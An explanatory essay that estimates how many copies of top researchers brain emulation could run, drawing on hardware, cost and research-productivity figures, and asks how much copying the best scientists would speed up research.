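# Mass copying of top researchers in a world of brain emulations

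## Brain emulation, collective superintelligence and the human-level start

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Researchers would scan that person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) require the model to be faithful enough to behave "in essentially the same way as the original brain". An emulation is therefore a software model that behaves as the scanned person would. That person is called the original.

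Because a brain emulation is software, whoever runs one can save a snapshot and start any number of identical copies from that file. The copies that descend from one original make up a clan. If the original was among the best chemists or chip designers alive, the operator could have a thousand or a million copies of that person for the price of the hardware. How much faster would research go, and how much power would the owner of the copies hold?

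### What counts as an emulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation also reproduces how the system does it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a brain has a state x(t) that changes under dynamics f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with dynamics F, simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs from nearly the same starting state and the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model will track its original indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

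*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A model trained on a great physicist's papers would have the same defect, which would show on the problems the physicist had not yet reached.

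Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the original person's memories and skills. Copying a top researcher requires an individual emulation that can also do every task in some normally human job, an ability the roadmap lists separately. The generic kind may well come first. Schons expects this in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), because modellers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have any particular person's expertise. Someone could educate one and then copy it, but with no track record to go on, they couldn't be sure beforehand that it would become a top researcher.

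Copying a good scientist does not require understanding what makes them good. The roadmap's working hypothesis is that emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, but only a modest understanding of what the brain as a whole is doing. This depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the idea that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering and a simplified model can replace it. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. They thought this would require scans with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Some thought a network of spiking neurons would be too coarse to capture one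 individual, and that the model would also need ion channels and membrane currents.

Emulating a brain takes three steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, with electrodes or with fluorescent proteins that light up when a cell fires. They then map the wiring. They fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, researchers build a model and tune its parameters until its activity matches the recordings. The wiring map shows which cells connect, and the recordings help to show how strongly and how fast the cells act on one another. This kind of mapping destroys the brain, so the original of a clan would be dead before the first copy ran.

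No human emulation exists in late 2026. According to Schons, a viable one must include the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells, modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the rewiring that comes with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems ran a fruit-fly brain in a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and an emulated researcher would need to form memories to be useful. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, also put it a few decades off in May 2026.

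De novo AI, which engineers design or train without copying a brain, already does research. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In December, Anthropic released a counterexample, found by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that mathematicians had worked on for decades. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. AI still does badly at whole machine learning projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique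 as good as one in a human paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gain.

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulations. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) points out that Hanson assumed emulations would arrive long before AI built from scratch otherwise would have. That order now looks unlikely. Scientists copied in the 2040s would join laboratories that already had many machine researchers, so they would add less.

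### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the roadmap, described three forms of mind greater than ours in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, much as humans do things that no other animal can. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that their joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Collective superintelligence* takes this wording from the book. Each copy of a researcher is a human mind, so a clan running at human speed could become superintelligent only collectively.

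A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle, where different engineers can work on different components, and running a hamburger chain, where each branch has its own staff. Other work is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

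The guide identifies three disadvantages of the collective form compared with the speed form. The task has to split into parts that can be done in parallel, communication overhead between the parts is higher, and no single part gets done any sooner. This seems to imply that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The one counterexample the guide considers is diversity, since the members of a group know different things and try different approaches. Copies of a single person start with the same knowledge and habits, so a clan of them has less of this advantage than a university department.

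The three forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each can do by itself. He judges them equal in indirect reach, which also includes what each could do through the things it builds, because each could eventually create the other two. A large body of human-level researchers might design hardware that runs them faster, or a de novo AI of higher quality than any of them. The argument doesn't establish how long this would take. Everyone else would have only that long to respond, which would be almost no time if the collective built its successor in a year rather than a century.

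### The human-level start

Takeoff is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to something far more capable. Eth hopes that emulations would make it gentler than de novo AI would, since the world already held seven billion human-level minds in 2017 and none had taken over. On this view, starting at that level would give people a safety margin, with the time and relative advantage to notice and correct problems. But a million human-level minds together have more than human-level power, especially if they share one person's aims. Bostrom was unsure that emulations would make takeoff slower. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the same series, one reason he considered for expecting a slower takeoff was that emulations might be not much better than humans, "just faster and more populous". But greater speed and numbers would themselves be advantages over humans, which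 weakens that reason.

### From copies to the pace of research

Whether numbers alone could use up the safety margin depends on a chain of quantities. The first is N, the number of copies at work. The second is the talent multiplier, q, which is the expected output of a copied researcher divided by that of an average researcher in the field. N copies therefore do the work of q × N average people. The third is the parallel exponent, λ (lambda), the power to which one raises research input to get the pace of progress. When λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and when λ is below 1 it does less. If a field has H human researchers before the copies arrive, then

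pace after ÷ pace before = ((H + qN) ÷ H)^λ

If a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers gains a million copies, each three times as productive as the average researcher, its research input rises about 300-fold. With λ at 1, the field would make a century of progress at the old pace in four months. With λ at 0.5, the speed-up is about 17-fold and the same progress takes nearly six years. With λ at 0.25, it takes 24 years. The formula treats one researcher of talent q as equal to q average researchers. If talent behaves more like speed, so that the best people reach results that no number of average researchers would reach together, q should be applied outside the exponent, which gives it more weight.

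Opinions on λ differ by enough to change the answer. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter concluded that adding more scientists now achieves roughly nothing, which implies a λ near zero. An experimenter who had worked on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, read the history differently. The first graphene experiments were simple and earned a Nobel Prize, but some years later a publishable paper could require a stack of graphene and boron nitride sheets, wired in exact positions and clean on every surface. If problems get harder in this way, extra scientists may have been what kept progress going, and λ could be well above zero. The experimenter also doubted that science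 could keep up its present pace if it were cut back to its size in the 1700s. Another commenter observed that the historical record fits either account, so λ can't be estimated from it without a separate measure of difficulty.

The chain leaves out speed and assumes that every copy thinks as fast as a living person. Eth reports Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster, which would far outweigh everything else. A clan running at that speed would finish its thinking 1,000 times sooner whether or not the work could be divided, so λ does not affect the gain from speed. Quick results from a fast clan would therefore reveal little about the value of copying. An actual owner might well prefer to use some of the hardware for speed, so the effect of copying alone is a low estimate of what emulation could do.

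Coordination and divergence both reduce the gain from copying. Copies have to divide the work, report to one another and check what they receive, which leaves them less time for research. Copies of one saved state also diverge, because they have different experiences from the moment they start. After a year on separate problems, each has learned things that the others have not.

Copied researchers can work on brain models and computer chips as well as on chemistry. If their work makes emulation cheaper, the same budget pays for more copies, who can then work on reducing the cost further. This feedback can keep accelerating progress after the initial jump, as long as each round of savings pays for enough new researchers to overcome the greater difficulty of achieving the next.

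## How many emulations the first hardware could run

Hardware limits N, the number of copies at work, because each running copy needs enough computing power to emulate a whole brain. That amount depends on how much biological detail an emulation must include, which nobody knows yet.

### What one emulation needs

An emulation needs arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. It also needs memory to hold the current state of every part of the model. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated both for several levels of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 8 petabytes, or 8 million gigabytes. A model of the brain's electrophysiology, which divides every neuron into many compartments and computes the electrical currents in each, would take 10²² FLOP/s and 10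 petabytes. Adding the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each compartment would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s and an exabyte, which is a thousand petabytes. Most of the roadmap's workshop participants favoured this range of detail, across which the arithmetic needed varies by a factor of ten million.

Zanichelli and colleagues redid the calculation in 2025 for two models. In the simpler one, each neuron sums the current it receives, leaks some of it, and fires and resets when the total crosses a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with explicit ion channels, and each synapse (the junction between two neurons) has a supply of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts the human requirement at 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.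 The FLOP/s figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's electrophysiology estimate, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments in a human brain, whereas five per neuron gives 430 billion.

A rough calculation gives similar figures. A human brain has 86 billion neurons but between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, so the synapses account for most of the memory and computation. Storing one 32-bit number for each synapse takes 0.4 to 4 petabytes. Simulations usually update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates a second, and each update takes at least one operation.

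These figures are probably too low for a copied scientist. Neither of the 2025 models includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so an emulation based on either could not remember yesterday's experiment. Each additional number stored per synapse adds 0.4 to 4 petabytes. Both models also omit hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

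### Why memory and communication run short first

For decades, processors have improved faster than the parts that supply them with data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed twenty years later, has 540 times as much memory and does arithmetic 42,000 times as fast.

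Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for measuring AI hardware, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 3.3 terabytes a second. Storing the 1 to 3 petabytes of a simple human emulation would take 12,500 to 37,500 of these chips. A full H100 holds 20 billion 32-bit numbers. Updating each of them 10,000 times a second, at one operation per update, takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is well within the chip's capacity. But reading the whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds, and the simulation has to read it every tenth of a millisecond. The processor would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for data, and the emulated person would think at about 1/240 the speed of a living one.

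Communication between chips adds a further delay. A neuron sends its signals to thousands of others, many of them on different chips, and the signals have to arrive before the simulation can move on. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. An earlier model of the human cerebellum ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer.

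Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Human cortical neurons at rest typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second, so most of the 10,000 updates a second change very little. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven method reduces the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. It also reduces traffic between chips. But it works poorly for detailed neuron models, whose currents change all the time, and it saves less in dense networks where many cells are firing. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the machine has to store silent synapses too. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed for event-driven simulation, has room for 128 billion synapses, so storing those of a human brain would take between 780 and 7,800 such machines.

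Companies that run large language models face the same memory problem, and chip designers are responding. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li (2026) compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. In a companion piece, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. New hardware is therefore improving in ways that matter for emulation, although a brain model moves data differently and may gain less.

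### Dividing the world's hardware by the need

The number of emulations that the world's AI chips could run today depends on their total computing power and memory. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reported in August that some sixty of the largest sites had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide. That implies a total of 44 million, which may be too high because some of the sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the total at more than 15 million in January. If both totals grew at the 2.6-fold yearly rate, they would reach about 65 million and 36 million by December. A fair round figure between them is 50 million H100s, which can do 5 × 10²² FLOP/s and hold 4 exabytes, assuming that the other chips in the stock have as much memory relative to their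 computing power.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per emulation | Memory per emulation | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies the memory allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons (2025 estimate) | 10¹⁹ | 1–3 petabytes | 5,000 | 1,300–4,000 |
| Electrophysiology (2008 estimate) | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 5 | 400 |
| Electrophysiology and chemistry (2008 estimate) | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte | 0.005 | 4 |

The smaller number in each row is the limit. With simple neurons, memory runs out first, so more efficient arithmetic would not allow more copies. With the detailed models, arithmetic runs out first by a wide margin, so memory is the limit for the simple models but not for emulation in general. One emulation that included the brain's chemistry would need 200 times all the AI hardware in the world.

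Even the figure of 1,300 to 4,000 copies is optimistic, because it assumes that event-driven methods work well enough for the chips to run emulations at human speed. Without those methods, each copy would need about 240 times as many chips to reach that speed, and the whole stock would support 6 to 17 copies. The chips that run one emulation also have to be close together, which rules out much of the stock. With event-driven methods, the sixty large sites could run 320 to 960 copies. A single electrophysiological emulation would need ten million chips working as one machine, which is most of the chips at the sixty sites combined.

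A few thousand copies would not transform a large field. The earlier example added a million copies to a field of 10,000 researchers. Adding 4,000 instead would raise research input only 2.2-fold, and running them would take all the AI hardware in the world.

### Dividing its rental value by a wage

That count assumes that emulation arrives tomorrow and ignores its price. An employer would ask when a copy will cost no more than the person it replaces, and how many copies the world could run then. Suppose, in round numbers, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a skilled researcher costs $200,000 a year. Renting one chip for a year costs $17,520, and renting 50 million costs about $880 billion. This seems the right order of magnitude, since Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Dividing the total rent by $200,000 gives 4.4 million copies at the break-even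 point.

When a copy costs exactly one wage, the number of copies is the hardware's total rent divided by that wage, however detailed each emulation is. The level of detail determines when emulations reach this break-even point. At break-even, a copy can occupy only about 11 H100s. The simplest emulation in the table needs 12,500 to 37,500, which rent for $220 million to $660 million a year, so it is between 1,100 and 3,300 times too expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that the amount of memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate the gap would close in 15 to 17 years, or sooner if programmers made the emulation smaller.

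The result changes in proportion to the assumptions. If the researcher costs $1 million a year, copying breaks even while each copy still needs 57 chips, and the world could then run about 900,000 copies. The calculation also includes rent for every hour of the year, even while the copy sleeps, so an operator who paused copies outside working hours would break even earlier. But nobody could rent all the world's chips at the going price, because trying to would drive the price up. A project that obtained a tenth of them could run 440,000 copies.

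### Which obstacle falls last

One calculation gives a few thousand copies at most and the other gives millions. Which is closer to the number that could run when emulation first works depends on what had been delaying it. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg worked out the general argument for AI of any kind in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from a common forecast that cheap, powerful hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

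If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it. That machine will be close to the largest they can get, so they will have no spare hardware for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper or more plentiful. If software is the last obstacle, because the necessary insights come slowly and one after another, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck. When they succeed, the available machines will be far bigger than one system needs, and their owner can use the spare capacity, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue consistently for a breakthrough that comes late and also unfolds gradually.

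Sandberg noted that the same reasoning applies to emulation, with neuroscience or brain scanning in place of software. However, Zanichelli and colleagues say that fitting the model to the recordings may also take a great deal of computing, though they give no estimate. If fitting takes more hardware than running the emulation, whoever makes the first one will already own enough to run several copies, even if hardware was the last obstacle.

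Sandberg (2014) later simulated 100,000 possible histories in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* to estimate how likely the different possibilities were. For each history, a program randomly drew the level of detail required, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices, and dates by which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived once the last requirement was met. In half of the histories where it arrived, it did so before 2064. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

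The number of emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first arrived varies enormously between histories. When hardware came last, it would buy at most one, and as little as a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below 1,000, but the top quarter of cases reached several billion. Sandberg doubted that the extreme cases deserved much weight, since they arise when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of progress in computing. Electricity might also limit the number, since in some histories a single emulation used more power than the world was generating.

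These percentages are weak evidence about which obstacle will be last. Sandberg described the inputs as largely personal guesses, and the order of the obstacles changed with the computer price data. With an older set of prices, neuroscience was last in 51% of cases and hardware in 32%. The model does show how much the amount of warning depends on which obstacle is last. If hardware is last, people will see working emulations of small animals, then larger ones, and can estimate when a human one will become affordable. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly in a field that most people had dismissed. If scanning is last, there may be few scanned brains to choose from, so many copies would come from a few originals.

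The 2025 evidence points towards an overhang. According to the three-page summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025), the main barrier to better models is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every cell in any animal's brain, not even a worm's. If simple neuron models are detailed enough, the world already has the memory for more than a thousand human emulations and lacks only the data to build one. On that assumption, the overhang already exists and grows with every shipment of chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

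That growth cannot last into the 2040s, because spending is already so high. Epoch AI says that a further acceleration in chip production would take dramatic economic changes. But chips can keep getting cheaper even if spending stays flat. If the first emulation runs in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic date, and memory keeps getting cheaper at the roadmap's rate until then, the same yearly spending would support 50 million to 150 million emulations with simple neurons. For electrophysiological emulations, where arithmetic is the limit, the roadmap's slowest and fastest trends give a range of 14,000 to 4.4 million. Including the brain's chemistry reduces that to between 14 and 4,400. Extrapolating 22 years from trends measured in 2008 is rough, but it shows that a shortage of data leads to a huge number of copies only if modeling the brain takes fairly little hardware.

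Researchers won't know how much computing an emulation needs until they have enough recordings to test which details a model can leave out. If the tests show that chemistry matters, the computing required will be a million times the 2025 estimate, and hardware may become the last obstacle. The shortage of data is what holds up progress in 2026, mostly in work on worms, fish and flies, but the last obstacle to emulating humans could be different. In 2010 Sandberg thought it would be safer for hardware to come last. Working harder on scanning and neuroscience now would make that more likely, because emulation would then arrive while computing was still scarce.

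### A slow first emulation or millions at once

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints two guest posts from November 2008 that seem to contradict each other about the first emulations. James Miller, an economist, expected the first emulation to run on hardware worth billions of dollars and to think perhaps ten times more slowly than a person. Shulman wrote that a project with government backing could immediately run "many millions of copies" at normal speed.

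Miller was describing a demonstration. He expected somebody to emulate a human as soon as it was possible, even at a large loss, because the first people to do it would win a place in history. In his example, a group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for the thousand hours it needs to prove its point. At $2 an hour for each chip, $300 million would now rent 150,000 H100s for that long, somewhat fewer than the average for the sixty largest sites. At a tenth of human speed, the emulation would do a hundred hours of thinking, or two and a half working weeks. Nobody would pay that much for so little of a researcher's time, but Miller thought the demonstration would change the world because everyone would expect emulations to become cheap within their lifetimes, and governments would spend trillions to get there first.

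Shulman's claim starts later, when an emulation can do skilled work for less than a skilled person's wage. His figure of millions of emulations follows from that condition in the same way as the 4.4 million above. If a copy costs half a researcher's wage, the figure doubles to nearly 9 million. Shulman was interested in this point because a project could then use its copies to make emulation even cheaper, a process he expressed as a growth equation.

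At full speed, Miller's emulation would cost about $26 billion a year, 130,000 times the researcher's $200,000. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, the range of trends in the roadmap, the emulation's cost would fall to the researcher's in 19 to 33 years. Better software would shorten the wait. Hanson expected programmers to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude easily at first, by taking shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. If they made emulation a thousand times cheaper this way, the wait would be 8 to 14 years.

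The two accounts are compatible. If hardware is the last obstacle, the stages they describe would happen in order, with a decade or more of warning before the second. If data is the last obstacle, Miller's stage may never happen, because running an emulation might already cost less than a wage by the time anyone can build one. The millionth copy could then start in the same month as the first.

Shulman assumed that a government could give his project a large part of the country's server farms. How much computing that would provide depends on the country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At break-even prices, all the American chips could run about 3.2 million copies and all the Chinese chips about 440,000.

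## What is gained by copying only the best researchers

An operator with room for a million copies would copy the best researchers rather than average ones. The talent multiplier, q, measures the gain from this choice, and its value of three in the first worked example was an assumption. A better estimate must account for how much more the best researchers produce than average ones, and how much of that difference is due to their brains.

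### How unequal researchers are

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists indexed in *Chemical Abstracts* and the contributions of physicists listed in a history of their subject. He found that the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60% of contributors had only one (Coile 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). Out of 10,000 authors, this rule predicts about 6,080 with a single paper, 61 with exactly ten, and fewer than one with exactly a hundred. The rule cannot hold for all n, because the average number of contributions would then be infinite. Comparing the best researchers with the average therefore requires a distribution whose tail falls off faster.

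William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He argued that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up. If these abilities multiply, someone who is 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. The logarithm of output is then the sum of the logarithms of the abilities. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of output would follow a bell curve, which is what it means for output to be lognormally distributed.

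Compounding success produces the same lognormal distribution, even among equally able researchers, because small early differences grow when each year's gains are proportional to what a researcher already has. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley link the lognormal to a process of this kind, which they call proportionate differentiation, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. The shape therefore can't show that the differences are innate. This matters in Shockley's case because he later promoted eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces those views to his 1957 paper.

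σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm, measures the spread of a lognormal distribution. When σ is 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, counted the papers of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious fellowship. A lognormal with σ of 0.75 fitted the counts better than any alternative they tried. The spread among all researchers is probably wider, since the fellowship excludes people who publish little. According to Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, more than a third of the staff in one of Shockley's typical laboratories published nothing in four years.

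Paper counts give a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) instead uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. A professor who expects to achieve more with a dollar of funding should be willing to pay more for it, so the answers indicate how productive professors believe they are. Among researchers in the same narrow field, and after adjusting for other differences, the person at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as the person at the 10th. For factories within one industry, the same ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. If the distribution is lognormal, a 29-fold gap implies a σ of about 1.3. Bertolotti and colleagues regard their estimates as plausible upper bounds,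 since they rest on hypothetical choices and on people's opinions of themselves.

### From a record to a multiplier

A σ of 1 lies between these two estimates. With that spread, the mean is e^0.5 (1.65) times the median, because a few very productive people pull it up. The top person in 10,000 is 3.72 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and so produces e^3.72 (41) times the median. This is 41/1.65, or 25, times the mean.

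Copies of that person would produce 25 times the mean only if everything that produced their record were in the brain. Suppose instead that the logarithm of output is the sum of two independent parts, each with a variance of 0.5. One part is stable talent, which every copy inherits. The other is luck, including the luck of holding a good position, and each copy gets a new random draw of it. The expected output of the copies can then be calculated in four steps.

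1. Anyone who comes first among 10,000 has probably had both talent and luck. Because the two parts have equal variances, the best guess is that talent supplied half of the 3.72, which is 1.86.
2. The guess is uncertain, and the remaining variance in talent is 0.25. Output rises exponentially with talent, so underestimates matter more than overestimates, and the expected output goes up by a factor of e^(0.25/2).
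3. Fresh luck with a variance of 0.5 raises the average output of the copies by a factor of e^(0.5/2), for the same reason.
4. Together these give e^(1.86 + 0.125 + 0.25), or 9.3 times the median. Dividing by 1.65 gives 5.7 times the mean.

So q is 5.7, less than a quarter of what the record suggests. If r is the share of the log-variance that is stable talent, the general formula for the top person in 10,000 is

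q = exp(3.72 rσ − r²σ²/2)

| Spread of output (σ) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Frota and colleagues) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 14 | 25 |
| 1.3 (from Bertolotti and colleagues) | 3.2 | 9.1 | 28 | 54 |

Searching more widely helps only modestly, because much of the best record's lead comes from extreme luck. With σ at 1 and r at 0.5, choosing the best record among a million researchers instead of 10,000 raises q from 5.7 to 9.5.

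If memory got cheaper at the rate Sandberg and Bostrom expected, hardware would raise research input as much in about three and a half years as a q of 5.7 does. Copying the best researchers may speed up research by less than it raises research input. If the parallel exponent, λ, is 0.5, a field made up almost entirely of these copies would progress only 2.4 times as fast as one with the same number of copies of average researchers.

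### How much is luck

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from a stable personal factor. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years, and modelled it as Q × p. Here p is the project's potential, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Q is how much a scientist makes of a given project, and it stays constant throughout a career.

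The model came from a finding about 2,887 physicists, that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first paper, while John Fenn won one in chemistry for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. But scientists differed consistently in the general level of their papers. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. For most scientists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

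Luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in impact between papers, since the log-variance of p is 0.93 and that of Q is 0.21. Over a career, however, good and bad draws largely cancel out. In the total citations of someone with 30 papers, this luck contributes a log-variance of only about 0.05, whereas Q and the number of papers together contribute 0.72. Someone choosing whom to copy should therefore look for a long run of good papers and discount a single famous one. Of the ways Sinatra and colleagues ranked physicists, ranking by Q picked out Nobel laureates best and ranking by number of papers did so worst.

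The same figures give another estimate of q. The top person in 10,000 by Q would have about 5 times the average impact per paper. If the number of papers a scientist writes is also a lasting personal trait, the top person in 10,000 by Q and number of papers combined would have about 16 times the average total impact. Both figures may be too low for a comparison with all researchers, because the sample of 2,887 physicists included only people who had been publishing for at least 20 years and left out those who quit early.

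High-Q scientists also gain more from additional attempts. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to collect about 30 citations, and writing another 100 adds only seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers would collect about 250, and another 100 would add more than 50. A large clan makes a huge number of attempts, so if great discoveries matter more than the total of ordinary ones, the formula for research input understates the value of talent.

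Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, objects that the findings may not require a talent factor. Authors often copy references from other papers, so papers that already have citations collect more. Simkin shows that an extended model of random copying could also explain why some scientists have so many highly cited papers. The objection is strongest against treating Q as a measure of ability, because citations measure attention as well as quality.

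A scientist may not work at a single level throughout a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models careers with periods of unusually high impact, and its model reproduces the differences between scientists as well as a constant Q does. If a streak comes from the scientist's state of mind, a brain scan taken after the streak would miss that state. If it comes from a rich topic, many copies could exhaust the topic quickly.

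### How much is position

A lasting difference between two scientists may come from something other than their brains. Sinatra and colleagues could not determine the source of Q, and said that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. If an operator copied someone whose high Q came from a well-equipped department, the copies would do less well than the operator expected.

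*The European research elite* (2025) describes two explanations for lasting inequality. According to the "sacred spark" theory, scientists differ from the start in ability and motivation. According to the theory of cumulative advantage, associated with the sociologist Robert Merton, early success brings resources and recognition, which make further success easier. In *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes*, Kwiek and Roszka (2024) sorted Polish scientists into ten classes by output, followed them for up to 40 years, and found that large moves between classes almost never happened. This finding helps predict careers, but it does not favour either theory, because both predict that people at the top will stay there.

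Cumulative advantage should make researchers of the same age more unequal as they get older. Frota and colleagues found this in Brazil, but the increase was slow. The Gini index for publications, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, was about 0.4 and was 0.019 higher for each decade since the PhD. Thirty years would add about 0.06, so most of the inequality seems to be present early. But the study compared older and younger researchers at one time, and all of them had done well enough to win the fellowship.

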